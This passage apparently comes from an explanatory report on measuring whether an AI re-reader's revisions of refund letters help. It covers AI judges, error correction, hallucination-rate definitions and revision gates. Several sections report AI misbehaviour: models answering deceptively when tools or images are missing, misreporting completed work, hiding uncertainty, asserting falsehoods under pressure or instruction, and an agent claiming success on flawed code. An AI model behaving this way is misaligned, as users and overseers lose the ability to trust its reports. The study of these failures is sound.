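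A false alarm can introduce an error. When Farrag's reviewers rejected correct programs, 35 of their 121 proposed fixes failed the tests or didn't run. Applying every proposed fix would have broken roughly 1.7% of the correct programs and repaired about 92% of the faulty ones. By the accounting formula, that is a net gain unless more than about 98% of the programs were correct to begin with.

Cuadron and Gupta found much lower accuracy. Their ten models judged finished code from the request chains, half of it correct and half wrong, and were right 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Accuracy was probably lower because Farrag's faults were mostly planted in short functions, while these were mistakes in whole projects that a coding agent had already failed to notice. An error that the shop's re-reader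 introduces while trying to improve a letter is probably more like the mistakes the agent missed.

Other tests of AI reviewers fall between these extremes. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses known defects from real proposed code changes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate the individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from Nature-family journals.

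| Source | Errors the AI reviewers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Farrag, verdict only | about 99% | 3.7% of correct programs |
| Cuadron and Gupta, lenient models | 5–23% | not listed here |
| Cuadron and Gupta, strict models | not listed here | 41–58% of correct code |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | about 33% at best | not listed here |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, leaving out two small open-weight systems | 11–81% | 1–23% of flags |
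| Litvak | 30–71% | not measured |
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | not measured | 14–18% of criticisms incorrect or unclear |

The false-alarm figures have different denominators. Farrag's is the share of right outputs that a judge rejects, whereas Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of flags that are false. The two can differ widely when errors are rare. Suppose a judge as good as Farrag's checked the 1,800 initially right claims from the earlier example, 54 of which the re-reader had made wrong. It would flag about 53 of the 54 errors and raise about 65 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be false, even though it rejects fewer than 4% of right outputs.

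Reliability also varies by type of error. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, flags about mathematics were false 30% of the time on astrophysics papers and 67% of the time on machine-learning papers, while flags about general issues were false 3% of the time. For comparison, the scientists in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study rated 8% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer as incorrect or unclear, and 21% of those from the worst reviewer.

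Pooling several judges catches more errors. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93, while the best one caught 71. But pooling also adds up the false alarms, and AI judges tend to repeat each other. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were all deletions. If the re-reader drops a sentence about the customer's right to appeal, a judge that sees only the new letter is unlikely to notice, so the shop should show the judge both versions.

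### Expert review of a random sample

Experienced staff remain the best judges of refund letters, but they can read only some of them. A random sample of 200 from the 2,000 letters should contain only about eight corrections and five introduced errors. The shop can find more of both by sampling changed outputs more heavily than unchanged ones, then weighting the results to match the proportions of each in the full 2,000.

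Experts' judgments aren't a perfect answer key either. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct. Some disagreement is inevitable with such material, but if two of the shop's own staff disagree that often, a 3% rate of new errors will be hard to measure. They should settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.

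Model judges can help find mistakes in the experts' labels. Farrag investigated every supposedly correct program that at least one model had rejected when asked for a fix, and found another 39 faulty ones. In 29 of those cases, a model had named the actual fault. This kind of search misses faults that no model noticed, so staff should also read some outputs that every judge accepted.

### Correcting for the judge's own errors

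If the shop knows whether a first verdict of "pay" or "refuse" was right, it needs no judge to assess a changed verdict, because any change makes a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right. A rewritten letter does need judging, because it can be right or wrong whether or not the first letter was right. Suppose staff have labelled the first letter on each of the 2,000 claims as right or wrong, the re-reader rewrites every letter, and a model judges the new ones. The judge catches 90% of wrong letters and rejects 5% of right ones. The re-reader's true rates are c = 40% and e = 3%, as before.

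| | Initially right (1,800) | Initially wrong (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Actually right after revision | 1,746 | 80 |
| Actually wrong after revision | 54 | 120 |
| Judge accepts | about 1,664 | 88 |
| Judge rejects | about 136 | 112 |

The judge's figures give an e of 136/1,800, or 7.6%, and a c of 88/200, or 44%. A true gain of 26 right letters now looks like a loss of about 48, and the shop might switch off a re-reader that helps. Most of the distortion comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, which wrongly marks 87 of the 1,746 good letters as errors, more than the 54 real ones.

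The shop can undo this distortion if it knows how often the judge errs. Let q₁ be the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, here 0.95, and q₀ the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, here 0.90. If a share θ of some group is really right, the judge accepts θq₁ of the group correctly and (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) by mistake. Solving for θ gives:

true share right = (share accepted + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

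For the initially wrong letters, the formula gives (0.44 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85 = 0.40, which is the true c. For the initially right ones, it gives (0.9245 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85 = 0.97, so e is 3%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Kim, Yoon and colleagues checked a model judge against 164 pairs of criticisms that people had labelled, then used the formula to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

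The formula assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge is better than chance (q₀ + q₁ > 1). It also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the group used to measure it as on the outputs it is now judging, although the mix of right and wrong outputs can differ between the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using the same correction for several models assumes the judge treats them all alike.

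For a revision step, the judge must also be equally good at catching introduced errors and persistent ones. That is doubtful if the judge and the re-reader are similar models, because the judge may miss the same errors as the re-reader. Suppose the judge catches only 60% of the persistent errors. It would then accept 124 of the initially wrong letters, and the formula, still using 0.90, would estimate c at 61% when it is actually 40%. The shop should measure the judge separately on initially right and initially wrong cases.

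The formula is unstable when judges are weak, because it divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is then close to zero. For the code reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's test, this divisor was at most 0.15, so an error of one percentage point in the accepted share would become an error of nearly seven points in the result.

Even with a good judge, the shop has to estimate its q₀ and q₁ from a limited number of staff labels. With 200 right and 200 wrong letters labeled, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an e of 3% plus or minus 3.7 points. If staff instead checked 200 of the initially right claims after revision, without a judge, the margin would be about 2.4 points. Having the judge read more letters hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from q₁. A margin of one point would take about 2,400 right letters with staff labels, or about 1,100 claims checked directly. A model judge is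 therefore poor at measuring a rare introduced error, although it can still point staff to letters worth reading.

When the re-reader leaves many outputs unchanged, an easier way to reduce false alarms is to show the judge only the changed ones, since an identical output keeps its old label. If 1,700 of the 1,800 right letters stayed the same, the judge would reject about 51 of the other 100, close to the true count of 54 new errors.

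### Whether a model can notice its own errors

A revision step needs no separate checker if the model can recognise its own mistakes. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into three abilities: detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step and correcting the answer. Li gave three older models the same 500 arithmetic word problems, then tested each model on the ones it had got wrong.

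| | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 94.0% | 70.4% | 66.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 148 | 168 |
| Detected as wrong | 57% | 10% | 82% |
| Corrected when asked to check | 17% | 29% | 27% |
| Corrected with the model's own guess at the faulty step | 27% | 13% | 15% |

The weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors. Li suggests that stronger models' remaining errors are "deeper", more often a misreading of the problem than a slip in the arithmetic. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek's 17% is five corrections out of 30 errors, and its 95% interval, from 6% to 35%, overlaps those of the other two models. The models themselves also sorted the errors into types.

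There is better support for the claim that detecting errors and correcting them are separate abilities. Claude called only 10% of its wrong answers wrong but corrected 29% of them, presumably by solving the problem again without recognising the mistake. GPT-3.5 showed the reverse pattern, detecting 82% of its wrong answers but correcting a smaller share. That 82% may not show much ability to recognise errors, though, because Li tested detection only on wrong answers, and a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. Li also concludes that hints about the faulty step hurt every model, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight with the hints.

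When a model says its answer is wrong but can't find a faulty step, an earlier revision may have introduced the error. In the runs of Samanta and colleagues' experiment that ended this way, revision had made 51% of the initially right answers wrong and fixed only 2% of the initially wrong ones.

A model might fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better or because it doesn't apply what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error in different positions. In one version, the user's message contains the wrong statement, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement appears as the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The "blind spot" is the share of its success that the model loses in the second version:

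blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 60% of errors in users' messages but only 21% of the same errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models, none of which were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

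Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui attributes the failure to training examples, which rarely show someone making a mistake and then correcting it. Training one model further on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot.

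The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors, not ordinary use. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The benchmark also doesn't measure introduced errors, because every item already contains a mistake. "Wait" might also lead a model to change right answers to wrong ones, and the shop would have to measure how often that happens before adding the word to the re-reader's instructions.

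Tsui tested models from 2025 or earlier. Cuadron and Gupta's experiment offers a partial comparison with models from 2026. Each request began in a fresh conversation, so the agent read its own earlier code much as it would read someone else's. If models missed errors mainly because of where they appeared in the conversation, these agents should have noticed more of their mistakes, but at the next request they repaired only 8–30% of the newly failing tests. A single message that verification had failed raised this to 28–60%, while a restart without the message didn't help. The test differs from Tsui's because the agents were asked to carry out the next request, not to review the last one. Still, these agents seem mainly to have lacked a signal that something was wrong.

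With the extra repair round that the signal prompted, the share of chains in which a passing test broke rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. However, when Cuadron and Gupta told two models that correct work had failed, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left it passing.

### Obstacles that the model does not report

Some errors escape notice because the model leaves out what went wrong. If the re-reader can't open a customer's photo, it might decide from the text alone and write a letter that is true but doesn't mention the problem. A checker that looks for false statements would find none, even if the re-reader had replaced a right verdict with a wrong one because it couldn't see the photo.

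A report of success can be equally misleading when the model has detected no error. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a coding agent that added an unrequested requirement. The agent's code passed its own tests and it reported success, but the code failed the original task's hidden tests, and the fault carried over into the next two steps. Cuadron and Gupta found that requests building on an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often as those building on sound code. For the shop, it is safer to have the file system automatically record that a photo wasn't opened, because that record doesn't depend on the re-reader mentioning the problem.

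## How often deployed language models state falsehoods

The shop's break-even point depends on how many outputs are wrong before revision. A shop that hasn't yet built an answer key might look up a published "hallucination rate" for the model it plans to use. Published rates for a single model can range from about 1% to 87%, because testers ask different questions and divide the errors by different totals.

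### The choice of denominator

Five denominators are common.

- Per claim: the tester splits each text into single factual statements and counts the false ones.
- Per response: the tester counts the responses that contain at least one false statement.
- Per question asked: wrong answers as a share of all questions.
- Per question attempted: the same, leaving out questions that the model declined to answer.
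- Per question not answered correctly: wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions together, leaving out the right answers.

A refund letter with 20 statements, one of them false, has an error rate of 5% per claim and 100% per response. The per-response rate matters more if one false statement spoils the letter. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by the company Artificial Analysis, is scored on that basis, so a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement.

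For short questions, the measured rate of falsehoods depends most on how abstentions are treated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Sonnet 5, reports the model's results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall without web search. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% wrongly, and abstained on 26.6%. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, answered 73.4% correctly, a figure calculated from the wrong answers and abstentions reported in the same document.

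| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Abstained | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, per question asked | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Wrong, per question attempted | 36.1% | 22.2% |
| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 49.9% | 78.6% |

Sonnet 5's hallucination rate is 26.5%, 36.1% or 49.9%, depending on how it is defined. The definition also changes which model looks better. Mythos 5 gives fewer wrong answers per question, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one, so it looks much worse in the bottom row.

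If the shop's software acts on every answer and passes abstentions to staff, the useful rate is the one per question attempted, which is the share of automated decisions based on a wrong answer. The rate per question asked gives the number of wrong decisions to expect from 1,000 claims. The bottom row shows how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, which is little help in estimating risk unless the shop also knows how often that happens.

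On AA-Omniscience, accuracy is a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate is a share of only the questions the model didn't get right. An article on the website Live in the Future lists GPT-5.5 with 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, which is about 37% of all questions, or 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. The article instead divides 86 by 57 and concludes that the model gives about 1.51 confident wrong answers for every correct one. At that ratio, the right and wrong answers would add up to 143% of the questions.

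### Measurements on ChatGPT conversations

The measurements nearest to ordinary use come from OpenAI, which can test its models on the kinds of request that people send to ChatGPT. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took prompts representative of real conversations and had its models answer them with web browsing switched on. A grading model, also with web access, then picked out the factual claims and marked major and minor errors. OpenAI published these rates:

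| | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures are out of date, but they show how errors per claim relate to errors per response. Only the claims column includes minor errors. At the rates shown, gpt-5-thinking made roughly one wrong claim for every three responses, yet fewer than one response in twenty had a major error. Most of its errors must therefore have been minor or concentrated in a few responses. The last column matters too, because a model can reduce its errors per response by saying less. The faster gpt-5-main made fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, which partly explains why its improvement was larger per response (44%) than per claim (26%).

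People who independently judged the claims the grader extracted agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement on one claim in four is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. The models' ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, provided the grader errs about equally often on each model.

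Later figures seem to confirm that the measured error rate depends on the test. According to the news site AIgazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reported that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its responses had a major error. Only months earlier, the figures had been 4.5% and 4.8%. A change in the model would hardly explain why one rate fell to a quarter while the other rose by half, so the prompts or the grading probably changed. On the newer test, GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5 Thinking. Only 0.8% of its claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its responses, about one in seventeen, still had a major error.

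### Improvements on deliberately hard prompts

OpenAI's 2026 system cards mostly report improvements on conversations chosen because models tend to fail on them. These results are useful for comparing models, but OpenAI warns against reading them as error rates in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. Sol made slightly fewer errors overall and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the version of Sol that went into ChatGPT that month made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, flagged failures, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical,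 legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, with the clearest gains when the model had little time to reason.

A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%, which are very different situations for the shop. Multiplying the reductions together to update the GPT-5 figures would also be a mistake, because the cards use different prompts and comparison models.

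Flagged conversations also over-represent whatever the older models got wrong, so a newer model with different weaknesses may look better on them than it would on a fresh sample. And users can flag only the errors they notice. Such a set consists of initially wrong outputs, so it can show how many old errors a new model avoids, but not the errors it makes where the old model was right.

The June card also describes a method closer to ordinary traffic. OpenAI takes a random sample of past text conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. The new model generates a new final reply to each, and another model labels the replies. In this simulation, replies that hid uncertainty were 10% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and replies that misrepresented what work had been completed were about 30% less common. OpenAI calls the rate of fabricated facts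 "very low", but notes that the labeling model is less precise for that category. When OpenAI compared simulated rates for GPT-5.5 with that model's real traffic, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a simulated rate of 100 in 100,000 could easily correspond to a real rate of 67 or 150.

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reported that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of test cases. This figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's 4.5%, because it is a share of test cases rather than of individual claims, and an answer can misrepresent a story by leaving something out without stating anything false.

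### False statements about the model's own work

Most hallucination tests check facts about the world. A model that makes automated decisions can also misstate what it has just done, and a low error rate on those tests doesn't rule this out.

In 2025, OpenAI tested how often its models responded deceptively when something they needed was missing. With broken browsing tools, o3 did so 61% of the time, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking. When the images were removed from questions about charts, the rates were 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. This is like a shop asking a model about a customer's photo that never loaded. The problem has since shrunk further. In a test where the search tool was unavailable, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks picked to provoke dishonesty, Sol misreported its work four times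 as often as Astra.

Language models sometimes state falsehoods because of pressure rather than ignorance. The MASK test records a model's answer to a plain question, then checks whether pressure from a user or from the model's standing instructions leads it to contradict that answer. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 contradicted itself on 3.1% of the prompts, Mythos 5 on 8.6% and the older Sonnet 4.6 on 13.3%. Judging by AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5 has far more factual knowledge than Sonnet 5, but it contradicted itself more often. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, more readily follows instructions to assert something it has identified as false if it judges the harm to be low. If a shop instructs the re-reader to write "we have inspected your item" in every letter, the letters may therefore include that sentence even when nobody has inspected the item.

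Anthropic also gave its models small programs that handled bad data unreasonably, for example by recording a broken measurement as zero. In the most common failure, the model noticed the questionable step but reported the resulting numbers anyway. A checker that only verified that the model had copied the numbers correctly would have passed the report.

### Answers from memory

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known stress tests. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. Models have to answer from memory, without documents or tools. In October 2026 the company behind the test launched a new version that drops questions too easy to distinguish between current models. Most scores fell as a result, although the models hadn't changed.

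Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and refusing to answer doesn't change it. Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point gap means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The test defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is roughly 12/21, or a little under 60%.

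Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model judging by its name, is third with 8%. A model that refused every question would score 0%. A low rate on this definition shows that a model seldom gives a false answer when it lacks the correct one. The model may still answer few questions correctly, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

The questions are more like exam questions than refund claims, but the scores don't seem to depend on models having seen the questions before. Across 86 models, the net score on the published questions differed from the net score on the secret ones by only 0.2 points on average.

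### Answers with sources to check

Long answers are harder to test, because someone has to decide what counts as support for each statement. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asks models for inline citations and then checks those citations. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers.

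For the three text subjects, a judge model extracts individual claims, searches for each cited source and reads it in full where possible. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source can't be found or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages, imports and functions, and a single one fails the whole response. The average in the last row below therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

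| | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved the average for Opus, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions, as did Opus on programming. Search did most to stop models from citing sources that don't exist or getting a source's details wrong. On research questions, such failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with search, 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's weren't supported by the source. Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to PDF files, which the models could find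 but not open. The shop's equivalent would be a letter that cites the right clause of the returns policy but gets the deadline wrong, an error that checking whether the clause exists wouldn't catch.

Depending on the model, 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The hallucination rate tended to rise with each turn in the text subjects, but it fell in programming, where the follow-up questions became narrower.

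Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses to check the judge. The judge agreed with them 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% of the time on whether the content matched. The students agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. This level of agreement is decent for such material, but the check covered only research questions.

Fan and colleagues deliberately asked about niche material, and they tested models from 2025, so current ones probably do better. The results don't describe commercial legal software either, because the models were general-purpose, even though most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of such software by Magesh and colleagues.

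### One model on several tests

The effect of the test is easiest to see when the model stays the same, so the next table lists results only for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on. LongFact tests detailed answers on well-documented topics, and SimpleQA tests answers to short factual questions. Fan and colleagues report the SimpleQA result with search and the LongFact figure, which is for the GPT-5 family as a whole. OpenAI reports the results for ChatGPT prompts and for SimpleQA without search.

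| Test | Web access | Errors divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | no | claims | about 1% |
| ChatGPT prompts | yes | claims | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT prompts | yes | responses, major errors only | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA | yes | questions asked | at most 4.9% |
| SimpleQA | no | questions asked | 40% |
| HalluHard, legal | no | claims | 46.9% |
| HalluHard, research | no | claims | 87.3% |

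The two SimpleQA rows show how much search can help when a web page states the answer outright. The two rows for legal and research questions use the same model, method and denominator, but differ by 40 points. Before trusting any of these numbers, the shop should ask which test is closest to writing its own letters. Those letters summarise a file given to the model, and none of the tests here measures that task directly.

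### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain confident errors in two steps. The first concerns initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If the training text mentions a birthday only once, the model has little basis for telling the right date from other plausible ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has had only this training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

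Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". They argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best guess has a probability q of being right, guessing scores q points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy even when q is tiny. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the ones that guess.

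Subtracting k points for a wrong answer changes the incentive. Guessing then earns q − k(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if:

q > k / (1 + k)

If a test deducts one point for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and nine points raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in a test's instructions, so that a model can abstain when its confidence is too low.

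Language models with similar accuracy can state falsehoods at very different rates. OpenAI reports that, on SimpleQA without web access, its small model o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. The remaining 1% and 52%, respectively, must be abstentions.

| Per 1,000 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
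|---|---|---|
| Right | 240 | 220 |
| Wrong | 750 | 260 |
| Not answered | 10 | 520 |

Ranking the models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though the newer model gave 490 fewer wrong answers and only 20 fewer right ones. The newer model's results look much better overall, but somebody still has to deal with the 510 extra questions it didn't answer. In the shop, those questions would go to staff, and if staff can't handle them in time, some customers will wait longer for a refund that a guess would have given them.

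The trade between fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones is usually less favourable. Sonnet 4.6 got 35.0% of AA-Omniscience questions wrong and, judging by its net score, about 49% right. Sonnet 5 gives about 85 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions than Sonnet 4.6, and about 20 fewer right ones, though Anthropic warns that a fault in Sonnet 5's training may have affected these results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score.

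Guessing can't be the whole explanation, since models guess more often on some questions they can't answer than on others. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to answer wrongly on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. If so, the shop should worry less about questions that make no sense than about questions on unusual products and rarely used policy clauses.

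More knowledge also reduces wrong answers, even when a model doesn't abstain. Mythos 5 abstains far less than Sonnet 5 but makes fewer mistakes because it can answer more of the questions correctly.

A test that penalises errors may still not suit an automated decision. The net score in AA-Omniscience takes off one point for a wrong answer, so a model maximises it by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A shop that wants to automate only verdicts with at least a 90% chance of being right needs a model that declines to answer much more often. A high net score doesn't show that a model will do this.

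### What a published rate can tell the shop

A published rate can give the shop a rough idea, perhaps a very rough one, of its baseline accuracy, p, before it has checked any letters. Suppose each letter makes six factual claims and the shop borrows the rate of 4.5% wrong claims that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking. If every letter with an error had all six claims wrong, only 4.5% of letters would contain an error. If no letter had more than one error, 27% would. If errors were independent, about 24% would.

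So p could be from 73% to 95.5%, even if the 4.5% applied exactly to the shop's letters. The break-even ratio of c to e, which is p/(1 − p), would then be between 2.7 and 21. A re-reader that corrects ten times as large a share of the wrong letters as it spoils of the right ones would raise accuracy if p were 73% and lower it if p were 95.5%. Checking 200 of the shop's own letters by hand would give a better estimate. If staff found errors in 30 of them, the estimated error rate would be 15%, give or take about five points.

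Published hallucination rates cannot give c or e. They describe answers written from scratch, while a re-reader starts from an existing answer and may be swayed by it, as Llama was when it read Mistral's solutions in Reitich's experiment. Even if a re-reader's advertised error rate held exactly for the shop's revised letters, it would show only how many letters ended up wrong, not how many the re-reader had corrected or spoiled. It would also leave out wrong verdicts in letters where every sentence is true.

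## Deciding whether to accept a model's revision

Measuring c and e on old claims shows the shop whether its re-reader helps on average, but the shop still has to decide what the payment software should do with each new verdict. The software can always keep the first verdict, always accept the revised one, or use a *gate*, a rule that chooses between them case by case.

### How a gate works and what to compare it with

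Some gates are applied before the revision and use only the first output to determine whether to run the re-reader, which saves money on the claims they skip. Others are applied after the re-reader has run on every claim, and select one of the two outputs.

Either way, the gate changes which corrections and introduced errors reach the customer. In the earlier example, the re-reader made 80 corrections and introduced 54 errors in 2,000 claims. Suppose the shop tries two gates.

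| Policy | Corrections accepted | Introduced errors accepted | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every first verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept every revision | 80 | 54 | +26 |
| Gate A | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| Gate B | 20 | 2 | +18 |

Gate B improves on the first verdicts, but the shop would get more right verdicts by removing it and accepting everything. A test that compares a gate only with the first verdicts would miss this, because it credits the gate with gains that come from the revision itself. (If one introduced error does as much harm as three corrections do good, Gate B becomes the best of the four.)

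Zhang, whose study of 29 open-weight models supplied some of the earlier examples, trained gates that allow or block a revision before it runs. The training cases have known answers, and the model has already answered and revised each of them. A program records what it can observe after the first answer, such as the probability the model gave that answer, how much more probable it was than the next most likely one, how long the text was and whether software could read it. A statistical method estimates which of these signals tend to precede corrections and which tend to precede introduced errors. The developer then sets a cutoff for running the revision and tests the gate on new cases.

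The gate has to predict the effect of the revision, which is harder than predicting whether the first answer is wrong. A model may assign low confidence to a wrong answer and still get it wrong the second time. Training data may also be scarce. Even if the shop's staff settled all 2,000 claims, the gate would have only 54 introduced errors to learn from, and fewer once the shop set some claims aside for testing.

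A cruder gate allows or blocks the revision for whole groups of cases. Reitich estimated c and e for each difficulty level of the arithmetic problems and allowed the revision only where the accounting formula predicted a gain. When Llama read Mistral's solutions, the rule blocked revision at all five levels, which avoided a fall in accuracy from 84.9% to 64.9% on new problems. A rule that never allows the revision is the same as the first policy, but the shop would need the measurements to know that this policy was the right choice.

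### Results for 82 combinations of model and task

Zhang compared the three policies on yes/no reading questions, school arithmetic, and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Some models lacked results on some tasks, leaving 82 combinations, four of which had no working gate.

| | Reading | Arithmetic | Causal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model and task | 28 | 28 | 26 |
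| Accepting every revision lowered accuracy | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Gate beat both simple policies | 19 of 25 | 5 of 28 | 5 of 25 |
| Median gain of the gate over first answers | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |

Gates did best on the reading questions, where accepting every revision usually did harm. On the other two tasks, one of the simple policies usually did at least as well as the gates. The typical gain was small on all three tasks, but individual results varied widely.

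| Model and task | First answers | Every revision | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, causal claims | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal claims | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal claims | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate worked best on Qwen2.5-7B. Accepting every revision lowered the model's score by more than eight points, but the gate let through enough useful changes to raise it by five instead. For Qwen3-Coder, accepting every revision raised the score by nearly 28 points, and the gate eliminated that gain, apparently by blocking almost every revision.

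Llama's result looks like a tie between the gate and accepting everything, but the counts show a difference. Accepting everything produced the 381 corrections and 44 introduced errors reported earlier. The gate let through 369 corrections and 24 introduced errors, so it prevented nearly half of the new errors at a cost of 12 corrections. A shop that worries most about spoiling right verdicts would value that far more than the 0.6-point rise in accuracy suggests. (Zhang could not confirm that both sets of counts cover exactly the same problems, although they agree with the reported accuracies.)

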